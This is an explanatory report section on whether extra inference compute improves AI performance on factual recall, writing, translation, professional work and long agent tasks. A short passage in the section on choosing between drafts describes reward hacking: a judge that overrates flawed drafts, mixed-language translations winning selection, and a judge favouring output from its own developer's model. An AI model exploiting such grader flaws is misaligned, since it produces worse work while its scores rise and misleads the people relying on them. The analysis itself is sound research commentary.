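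Priming can go wrong because the model may invent the related facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, 41% of attempts on SimpleQA-Verified were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of this gap reflects question difficulty, since harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This filter has limited practical use because it relied on web search to check the facts, and a model with web search could look up the answer itself.

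### Training a model to search its memory

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, so the models may not have learned to search their own memory well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved gpt-oss-20b's recall but not its mathematics. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to think about trivia questions, rewarding only correct answers.

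| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. On TriviaQA, the average length of the model's thinking rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, so the improvement took very little extra inference compute. The reasoning did not look any deeper either. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one answered Rudyard Kipling at once.

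Training can improve recall even without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to answer factual questions immediately, then tested them on facts that weren't in the training questions. The models' average accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 25% to 39%. One or two answers from a trained model were as likely to include the right one as 16 or 32 answers from the original. The gap between the trained and original models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that the original models already held many of these facts but rarely produced them.

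Extra inference compute couldn't replace this training. A vote among 32 immediate answers from the original models barely helped, because the right answer was seldom the most common one. But the training didn't meaningfully improve scores on SimpleQA, where the original models were right only about 4% of the time, which left few correct answers to reinforce.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the medical code tests, also checked whether such training could help a model recall facts unrelated to the training questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts it had apparently never seen, then tested it on other facts that appear often in web text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Its accuracy on these rose from 0% to 10.1% with reinforcement learning, but only to 1% when it was trained to copy the correct answers. The 1% result is a useful control because a few of the failures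 would have turned into successes by chance.

### Steep at first, then mostly flat

These gains are compatible with the flat results of Zhao and colleagues, whose lowest settings usually still allowed some thinking, while the recall studies start from none. GPT-5 mini, for example, already wrote about 300 tokens at low effort in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, gpt-oss-20b scored 45.2% on TriviaQA without thinking and 60.1% with an average of 94 thinking tokens. When Zhao and colleagues made the same model reason more than eight times as long, its accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed. These two tests used different questions, but the two Gemini 2.5 models showed the same pattern on a single benchmark, improving up to 1,024 tokens and not beyond.

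Long thinking about a fact is often a sign that the model won't find it. Ma and Hewitt found that gpt-oss-20b averaged 41 tokens on TriviaQA when it recalled the answer and 174 when it didn't.

The curve doesn't always flatten so early. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models for published properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve. Knowledge of chemistry is rarely enough to predict the third digit of a measurement, so a model that often gets it right has probably memorised the value. Significant signs of recall appeared in 47 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset at the lowest thinking setting, and in 89 at a setting of about 1,024 tokens.

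The researchers also tested five of the models at higher settings. On the most widely copied datasets, recall generally kept rising as the models used more tokens. Part of the rise on one toxicity dataset may be because the model has to convert the remembered value into other units, but the researchers have no explanation for the rest. Claude Opus 5 reproduced more than half of the values in two datasets to three digits, using between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens as the other four models.

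Questions that ask for many facts may also need longer thinking. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Thinking improved the accuracy of every model they tried it on, but supplying the relevant Wikipedia page helped far more, adding 34 to 65 points. The page would help just as much if the model had stored the facts but couldn't recall them, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that missing knowledge is the main obstacle. Calderon and colleagues' storage test could distinguish between the two explanations.

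### What a cap would leave

On questions about single facts, limiting a model without search to 3,000 tokens per question would probably reduce accuracy very little. On all five sets of questions that Ma and Hewitt used, the original gpt-oss-20b averaged fewer than 190 tokens of thinking even when it failed. The Gemini 2.5 models had stopped improving by about 1,000 tokens, and the benefit of meaningless text peaked at about 2,000. The estimate is less certain for the hardest stored facts, because Calderon and colleagues only compared the default thinking setting with no thinking and didn't test different lengths.

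Their results do show the largest loss such a cap could cause. With no thinking, GPT-5 would recall 62% of the facts instead of 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro 72% instead of 88%. If half of the facts that GPT-5 recovered by thinking needed more than 3,000 tokens, it would still recall about 73% under the cap.

The cap would matter more for a ten-item list if each item took several hundred tokens to recall, and for molecular values that models recall only after long thinking. It would also rule out most serious searching, since Argus used 400,000 search tokens per question even for its lowest score. But a developer could offset some of the loss in recall by training the model. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer 46% of Natural Questions correctly, up from 30%, without any thinking tokens.

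## Do writing, advice and professional judgement gain from more computation?

Writing, advice and professional judgement usually gain from more computation, but less than mathematics does. The gain depends heavily on how the model uses the computation. Thinking longer before a single answer barely improves creative writing or translation, and it doesn't help with questions about teaching methods. Models do better when they revise a draft, check a finished document or choose among many translations. Most of these tasks have no exact test of success, so graders may miss some of the improvement.

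### Teaching exams

Some questions of professional judgement have an answer key. For *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 10,012 questions from exams for teachers in the United States, China and India. Nearly nine in ten are multiple choice. Two large open models graded the written answers using scoring criteria based on the exams.

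The researchers gave Qwen3.6-35B the same questions with thinking on and off. Scores were higher with thinking on in 18 of 20 groups of questions. The table shows the largest gain they highlight, the two losses and the other test of teaching principles.

| Questions | Change with thinking, in points | Extra characters written |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Praxis, US) | +26.1 | 3,831 |
| Pedagogical principles (Praxis, US) | +0.9 | 5,823 |
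| Pedagogical principles (China) | −2.1 | 4,491 |
| Structured interview (China) | −1.7 | 5,216 |

These figures conflict with the model's overall results in the same paper. Both losses are on Chinese exams, so every group of Indian questions should have gained, but the model's overall Indian score fell from 77.1% to 76.6% with thinking. Its Praxis score rose by only 0.7 points, while two closely related models gained 7.2 and 8.8. The overall scores may be wrong, but the 26.1-point gain is uncertain until somebody explains the conflict.

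The contrast between subjects holds across the Qwen3.5 family. Thinking added 4.5 to 10.8 points on basic literacy and knowledge and 4.0 to 7.9 on teaching a particular subject, but it changed scores on pedagogical principles by no more than 1.3 points in either direction.

High starting scores don't fully explain this. Thinking raised the 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5's score on subject teaching by at least four points, to 90.4%, but raised its score on pedagogical principles by at most 1.3 points, to 89.2%. A more likely explanation is that the answer to a pedagogy question often depends on which teaching principle the examiners favour, and a model that hasn't learned this can't calculate it.

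### Creative writing

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without thinking on writing tasks and mathematics. AI judges scored the writing out of 100.

| Model | Writing (WritingBench) | Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → R1 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

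Only the first row uses the same weights throughout, but all three show the same difference. Gains on a second writing benchmark were 0.3 to 0.6 points.

The models' reasoning also differed between the two kinds of task. On mathematics, it included checking answers and going back after finding a mistake, while on writing it was mostly planning and rarely included checking or reconsidering.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to revise. One model wrote a draft, a judge model criticised it, and the first model restated the criticism as its own reasoning before rewriting the draft. The researchers kept the revisions that raised the judge's score and trained on 3,000 of these examples. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for finding a real problem, proposing a suitable change and carrying it out.

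The WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, close to GPT-5's 85.9. But ordinary reinforcement learning reached 78.4, and 80.2 when the model was first trained to imitate another model's answers. Learning to revise therefore accounts for perhaps two to four points of the 12-point gain. The training reward was based on another model's judgements, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce text that such judges rate highly.

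### Translation

Longer thinking does little for translation either. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on literary, medical and other texts. The general-purpose open models improved slightly when allowed about 100 thinking tokens, but raising the limit to 2,000 brought little further gain. Raising Grok-3 mini from low to high effort changed its average score by less than 0.1 on a 100-point scale.

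Models trained on one kind of literary translation kept improving on that kind of text as they used more tokens, up to about 500. On whole literary documents, they used even more tokens but did not consistently improve.

Having models edit their own translations worked better. Without thinking, models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights often failed to improve on their first drafts, but with 500 or 1,000 thinking tokens they did so consistently. The 32-billion-weight model improved its drafts without thinking, and adding thinking brought no further gain.

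Producing many drafts and choosing one can help even more. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), Tan, Mitani and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models translate each passage up to 1,024 times. A small model trained to estimate translation quality then picked one draft. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages at each model size.

| Model size (billion weights) | One draft | Best of 1,024 |
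|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

A human translation scored 73.5. The largest model gained only about 1.7 points per tenfold increase in drafts, while the two smallest gained more than three times as much.

### Medical and legal questions

Models answer medical exam questions more accurately with a moderate amount of thinking. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions to such questions, then varied how long the models could think. Accuracy rose as thinking increased to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off.

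Asking the original 32-billion-weight model to reason step by step raised its average accuracy only from 60.7% to 61.0%. After training on 1,000 worked solutions, it reached 68.2%. A thousand examples can't add much medical knowledge, so most of this gain probably came from learning to reason at length with knowledge the model already had.

Missing knowledge limits the gains from more computation. One question required knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. A 7-billion-weight model trained on the smallest dataset lacked this fact and answered wrongly, even though it reasoned the longest. The same model trained on 23,000 examples got it right after fairly brief reasoning, as did the larger model. Making models reconsider their answers several times brought little improvement.

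Models may keep improving with more computation if they can look things up. In *RAR2* (2025), a model's thoughts guide a search for medical documents, and accuracy on exam questions tended to rise as the model pursued more lines of thought in parallel. These questions have one right option, so they don't test whether a model can give a patient a clear explanation and suitable caution. HealthBench does score advice, and AISI found that performance on it was flat beyond 16,000 tokens.

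There is little evidence on whether more computation improves legal advice, and there seems to be no published comparison of effort levels on legal advice alone. *PRBench* (2025) has 1,100 finance and law tasks written by professionals, with 19,356 scoring criteria. The best of 20 models scored 0.37 on the hard legal tasks and 0.39 on the hard finance tasks, which left much room for improvement.

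### Reports and office work

Gains are clearer for business documents. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write reports from supplied documents. Professionals wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task, such as whether a report identifies a particular financial risk, and a model judged whether each report met them. The table shows GPT-5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings.

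| Field | Minimal effort | High effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 56.8 | 70.6 | 13.8 |
| Consulting | 75.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| Finance | 61.1 | 63.7 | 2.6 |
| Physics | 51.6 | 49.3 | −2.3 |
| Overall | 61.1 | 65.9 | 4.8 |

High effort used 6.4 times as many output tokens, so the overall gain is about 6 points per tenfold increase in tokens. This is close to the 6.3 points that McFadyen and colleagues measured on Humanity's Last Exam. The reports were a quarter shorter at high effort, so the model didn't meet more criteria simply by writing more. Scores rose far more in chemistry than in finance from a similar starting point, but each field has only about ten tasks, and a different ten might reverse some of the differences between fields.

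*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or a legal document. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the results without being told who or what had produced them. Both o3 and GPT-5 did better as their effort setting rose from low to high.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of this test, in which models can search the web and run commands. Models also judge the results, and in the current version a panel of them compares results in pairs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The next table converts differences in Elo rating into the share of comparisons the higher setting should win against the lower one. The last row comes from AA-Briefcase, another of the company's agent tests.

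| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Expected wins for the higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1440 (low, no reasoning) | 1633 (maximum, with reasoning) | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1417 (medium) | 1462 (extra high) | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1755 (high) | 1769 (extra high) | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1758 (extra high) | 1796 (maximum) | 55% |

The large gain is between settings that are far apart. Increases near the top add little, and the GPT-5.2 difference is close to the margin of error. Similarly, on Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, which tests reasoning about long professional documents, Gemini 4 Neon met every criterion on 32.8% of tasks at medium effort and 33.4% at high.

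The difficulty of the work matters too. *JobBench* (2026), whose main tasks involve more complex professional work, found that GPT-5.4 gained 7.0 points between low and extra-high effort and improved with each increase in effort. By contrast, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) varied only the reasoning level on 14 jobs, such as coding invoices and processing refunds, and found that low effort was enough. The instructions for those jobs already contain the rules, and the model mainly has to follow them.

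### Choosing between drafts with an imperfect score

When no exact test exists, a system that produces several drafts has to choose one by some estimate of quality. Suppose that quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, and that the judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of N drafts then raises average quality by

r · m(N) standard deviations.

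Here m(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The gain therefore grows slowly even with a perfect judge. If r is 0.5, the system needs nearly 600 drafts to match the gain from ten drafts with a perfect judge.

Random errors of this kind only slow the improvement, but a flaw that the judge consistently scores too highly can reverse it. In the invented example below, the judge ranks ordinary drafts perfectly, but one draft in a hundred has a flaw that makes the judge rank it above all the others. The true quality of a flawed draft is one standard deviation below the average.

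| Drafts | Chance of choosing a flawed one | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | +0.9 |
| 20 | 18% | +1.3 |
| 100 | 63% | +0.3 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | −1.0 |

The judge's own score would rise with each row of the table. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that it is a particular risk for models whose drafts vary little.

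Tan and colleagues found a case of this in translation from English to Icelandic, a language the models handled less well. Some drafts mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and the model that chose between drafts scored these highly. As the number of drafts grew, the chosen drafts matched human translations less and less for every translation model except the largest. Several newer automatic measures still showed steady improvement because they also scored the mixed-language drafts highly.

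A judge may also favour writing like its own. Wang and colleagues had models grade reports by three other models and compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 nano was the judge, the gap between the report writers it favoured most and least, relative to the human grades, grew from 1.8 points at low reasoning effort to 5.0 at high effort. It favoured o3, a model from the same developer, the most. Giving a judge more computation can therefore make its choice between drafts less fair.

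Training a judge on human preferences helps it pick better stories. In *StoryAlign* (2026), a model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. When the pick of a small scoring model trained for stories was compared with another scoring model's pick, it was the worse one less than 30% of the time. The comparison doesn't measure how much readers gain from 16 drafts instead of one.

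### Can the graders see the improvement?

The flat curves could partly reflect poor measurement, and the best evidence for this comes from translation. BLEU, an older measure, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For English to Chinese, the largest Qwen2.5 model had a BLEU score of 40.6 with both one draft and 1,024. For Japanese, human ratings rose at every model size, although BLEU scores were again higher for larger models with one draft than for smaller ones with 1,024. A researcher using only BLEU would have concluded that the extra drafts achieved very little.

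Disagreement between graders also hides some improvement. In the GDPval study, professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66% of the time. If every disagreement is a random mistake, each professional picks the better document about 82% of the time. A true gain of ten points in the share of wins would then appear as about 6.5 points in a professional's results and 5 in the automated grader's results. Some disagreements are differences in taste, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues' aesthetic gap is so hard to measure.

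Noise of this size would make a gain look smaller but wouldn't hide it completely. It also can't explain why WritingBench scores differed greatly between models but barely changed with thinking. The judges could still be missing improvements that thinking brings, such as a less predictable plot. Human readers would have to compare the stories to find out.

More precise questions can make graders more consistent. When Wang and colleagues asked professionals whether a report met a specific criterion, agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. But criteria like these may leave out what makes one acceptable report better than another.

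### Are the models missing a step?

The other explanation for flat curves is that the model needs to do something besides think, such as research or revision. The translation results support this, since the models that improved their drafts by editing gained little from thinking before writing them. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost to human work mainly because of formatting, which it could see only by opening the file. Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its finished documents into images and inspect them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the share of presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate against human work rose by 5 percentage points.

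Revision helps less when the model can't recognise what is wrong. A model can easily see that a chart is badly cropped, but the medical models that lacked a fact couldn't notice its absence by rereading their answers. Rereading didn't reveal wrong beliefs either. One model correctly named the artery that stops a fused kidney from rising, then changed its answer when Huang and colleagues made it reconsider.

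Neither explanation fits the teaching exams well. Most of their questions have an answer key, so a judge's taste can affect only a minority of the marks, and multiple-choice questions involve no draft to revise. Access to textbooks might still help, because the model could look up which teaching methods the examiners expect.

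## How much computation do long tasks carried out by agents need?

An agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, needs more tokens for a longer task even if every step is easy, because it has to read, act and correct its mistakes throughout. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a skilled person an hour, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit doesn't always help, because some agents lose track of long tasks or can't tell whether they are making progress. When METR compared agents with people on a research project, the agents ran out of useful ideas much sooner.

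### Why easy steps add up

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model solving planning puzzles used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of a correct plan, regardless of the plan's length. At that rate, a 100-step plan would take about 4,700 tokens and a 1,000-step plan about 47,000, even though no single step is harder. Many of the wrong answers were near the top of the range of token use, which suggests that the model ran out of tokens. It did not reduce its token use by giving a worse plan.

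An agent with tools also has to read files, error messages and web pages, and it rereads its history at every step. If that history grows by 1,000 tokens per step, the agent reads 55,000 tokens in ten steps but about 5 million in a hundred. Most of this rereading takes little computation. Once the harness starts replacing old text with summaries, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

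Mistakes add to the cost. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, repeat a simple formula for tasks in which every step has to succeed. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the longest task that an agent completes with probability q has

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. With a 1% chance of error per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. With a 0.1% chance, it can manage 693.

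Extra tokens can lower the error rate. Suppose checking each step doubles the tokens used but catches nine out of ten errors, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. On a task of 693 steps, the chance of success rises from about one in a thousand to one in two. This works only if the agent notices its errors, and the formula leaves out the tokens needed to repair them.

Recovering by starting again takes more computation. *FC-SWE* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per task, including re-read text, that three versions of a model used to solve a given share of 500 software tasks. The agent could try each task several times and stopped at its first success.

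| Version of the model | To solve 50% | To solve 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 8.2 million | 13.6 million |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.4 million | 6.3 million |
| After training that takes failed attempts into account | 3.2 million | 5.1 million |

Gaining the last ten points increased the original model's token use by about two-thirds. Training cut the tokens needed to reach either target by more than 60%, so the number of tokens a task needs isn't fixed. The comparison is approximate because the researchers estimated output tokens from text length and some of the original model's logs were missing.

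### Tokens and human hours

In July 2026, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag security tasks. The software results came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the security results from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In both sets, tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. Because this held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that the tasks themselves require a minimum number of tokens, and that the agents weren't simply wasting them.

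Human time is a rough measure. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR typically timed about four attempts by software engineers at each task and averaged only the successful ones. Leaving out failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. Similarly, AISI's chart can't include tasks that no agent solved. If those tasks are long and need huge numbers of tokens, the chart understates how fast token use grows.

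AISI describes the relationship between task length and tokens used as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't say which quantity the exponent applies to. Its chart plots tokens against time, so it probably means that tokens grow as time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long would then need between five and ten times the tokens.

The same footnote gives round figures that don't fit this reading. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. With this exponent, an hour-long task would use at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which is hundreds of thousands rather than millions. If human time instead grows as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, an hour-long task needs between 60 and about 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

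The table shows how much the choice matters. It assumes that an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens.

| Relationship | 1 minute | 1 hour | 20 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time^0.7 | 114,000 | 2 million | 16 million | 26 million |
| Tokens grow in proportion to time | 33,000 | 2 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Time grows as tokens^0.7 | 6,000 | 2 million | 144 million | 389 million |

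The bottom row is closest to AISI's figures for both a one-minute task and a week-long task (billions of tokens). But The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, needed at least 30 million tokens, which is closer to the middle row. One real task isn't enough to show which row is most accurate, especially since the starting figure is an assumption.

Scatter in the data makes the exponent harder to interpret. If human times and token counts are both noisy, a line fitted to predict either one from the other will tend to be too shallow. The exponent could therefore be below 1 in either direction even if tokens were proportional to time. AISI calls the underlying work forthcoming, and the abstract of the related paper by Jorgensen and colleagues gives no exponent, so it remains unclear which variable was predicted from the other.

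### What a larger budget does to the time horizon

AISI also measured how the token budget affects a model's 80% time horizon on security tasks. This horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models available, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model.

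A fixed budget distorts such estimates. For example, an agent might use 2 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and have a budget of 10 million. It can make a full attempt at any task of up to five hours but can't finish a longer one, however capable it is. Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runs at the same task use similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate would drop steeply around five hours. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that the longer tasks were too difficult.

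The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. AISI had estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, time horizons on its security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the larger budget. If horizons at the smaller budget also doubled every 4.7 months during that year, then at the larger budget they would have doubled about every 2.9 months.

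Agents can use more tokens because they are doing larger jobs, or because they are using more compute for each hour of human work they replace. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating the two, because only the second makes AI more expensive relative to human labour. AISI's figures include both effects. The token budget rose 20-fold while the time horizon rose sevenfold, so the budget per human hour at the horizon nearly tripled, from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens.

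At that rate, human time grows roughly as the 0.65th power of the token budget, or 4.5-fold for each tenfold increase. This fits the reading that human time grows more slowly than tokens. But an 80% horizon depends on the model's ability as well as its budget, so it doesn't measure the smallest number of tokens a task requires.

The extra tokens are still cheap compared with an expert's time. Runs with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average, while 14 hours of an expert's work at $150 an hour would cost $2,100.

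The figures may exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget, because AISI estimated the horizons at small budgets by treating runs as unfinished once they passed the limit. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might skip some checks or write a rough solution early. A commenter on the same forum post raises this problem with METR's curves of cost against time horizon, which also come from cutting runs short. METR recommends telling people and agents their budget in advance, though it doesn't know how much difference this makes.

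### When a longer run stops helping

The gains in AISI's security tests were large, but *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that extending runs often stopped helping early. The paper tested agents on 496 tasks from seven benchmarks covering web search, coding, reasoning over long documents and tool use. Each agent had the tools for every kind of task at once and had to work out which ones it needed. GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 with only the relevant tools to 47.1 with all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 48.4 to 45.0.

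Li and colleagues lengthened the runs by telling an agent to continue whenever it tried to finish. Most agents improved at first, but their accuracy then levelled off or fell, and some got no steady benefit. On individual tasks, an agent often succeeded with a small budget and failed with a larger one. The researchers attribute this partly to memory. As the history fills with old attempts and tool results, the agent may lose a correct answer it already found.

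The researchers started a new run for each budget, so, as they acknowledge, chance could produce the same pattern. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task would switch between success and failure from one budget to the next half the time, even if its memory were perfect. The researchers also place a plateau where the next increase in budget brings no statistically significant gain, which for the model Qwen3-235B on search tasks was at 112,000 tokens. With 189 tasks and one run at each budget, that test could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

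These budgets are also far smaller than AISI's. Li and colleagues limited the length of each agent's history, to at most 128,000 tokens in the search example, whereas AISI's agents could use tens of millions of tokens in total and summarised their history along the way. Summaries alone don't explain the difference, because two of Li and colleagues' models levelled off even when they summarised their progress before each step. Advice from GPT-5 raised these models' scores, especially on coding, but they still levelled off.

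A difference between model generations is a more likely explanation. The newest models in this study date from 2025, and many models from before about November 2025 also levelled off early in AISI's security tests. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute gain more per inference token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models benefit more on easy ones.

Separate attempts had a different weakness in Li and colleagues' tests, which was that agents often failed to pick a correct attempt. Going from one attempt to four raised the chance that at least one was right by about half. But when an agent compared its attempts in pairs, the accuracy of its final choice was well below that chance, and in some cases methods of choosing became less accurate as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 generally judged the attempts less accurately than the agents that had made them did.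 One measure, how often an agent accepts its own correct attempts, is hard to interpret because an agent that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

An agent's performance also depends on how it divides its tokens within a run. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan et al., 2026) found diminishing returns when agents that operate websites considered more options at every step. Considering more options probably doesn't help with many steps, such as clicking the only relevant button, so the paper's method varies the compute from step to step. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* (Daruki, Hsu et al., 2026) found that longer runs by search agents tended to explore too little, while parallel runs repeated the same tool calls.

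### Research tasks at OpenAI

In real work, agents' success still varies widely on tasks that take a few hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on the company's own research. In October 2026, they succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need.

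| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fall more slowly with task length than the formula for independent errors predicts. Under that formula, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would fall to 21% on the longer ones, and a 23% rate would fall to 5%. The actual rates on the longer tasks were 35% and 13%. This could be because agents notice and repair their errors, or because researchers hand over a long task only when it seems suitable for an agent.

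The gap between monitoring and serving code is harder to explain, because an agent can test new serving code against a slower version, so it should be able to keep improving the code. Monitoring may be easier, since it consists largely of watching measurements and reporting problems. The results suggest that a good way to check the work isn't enough when a task is difficult for other reasons. They don't show how much a larger budget would help, because OpenAI's figures don't compare the same tasks at different budgets.

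Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's heaviest users of coding agents, its top researchers, run up bills of $23,000 a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months covered by an earlier OpenAI study, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention can keep an agent from using millions of tokens on a wrong approach, so the token counts for these tasks may understate how many tokens an agent would need alone.

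### Late and noisy feedback

AISI suspects that extra compute helps less when feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, but it treats this as an open question. Running a simulated business would be a difficult case. If an agent raises its prices and sales fall a week later, the cause could be the price, the season or a competitor. Thinking for longer on the day of the decision can't reveal which it is, and by the time the sales figures arrive, the agent may have summarized its earlier work and left out its reasons for raising prices. It would need to keep good records and perhaps test one change at a time.

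Feedback in research is often noisy too. METR (2026) studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR gave six models the record version from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds, and let them try to make it faster. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and experiments with 32 GPUs.

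Training times vary from run to run, so a useless change sometimes looks like an improvement. For example, if a single measurement has a random error of 1%, the average of eight has an error of about 0.35%. If an agent tests 650 useless changes and averages eight runs for each, the best one should look about 1.1% faster. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants. METR therefore did at least 40 more runs of every solution that seemed to make progress. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%.

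Even some of the real gains were of limited use. The contest's maintainer would have rejected several changes, such as freezing part of the network near the end of training, as too closely fitted to the exact target. METR estimates that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. The best of these included a faster way to load the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timing of each training step.

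### How people and agents use a larger budget

The contest also let METR compare the returns to human and agent work. Using interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of the work behind past records, METR calculated that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, even though later improvements should have been harder to find.

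For people, ten times the spending produced about ten times as many of these 1% improvements. The newer agents instead gained a roughly constant amount each time their spending doubled, at least into the thousands of dollars. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%, compared with 1.5% for the best agent.

METR summarises the comparison as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models. People put an estimated $250,000 of labour into the whole contest. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as the figures for the two best agents show.

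| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

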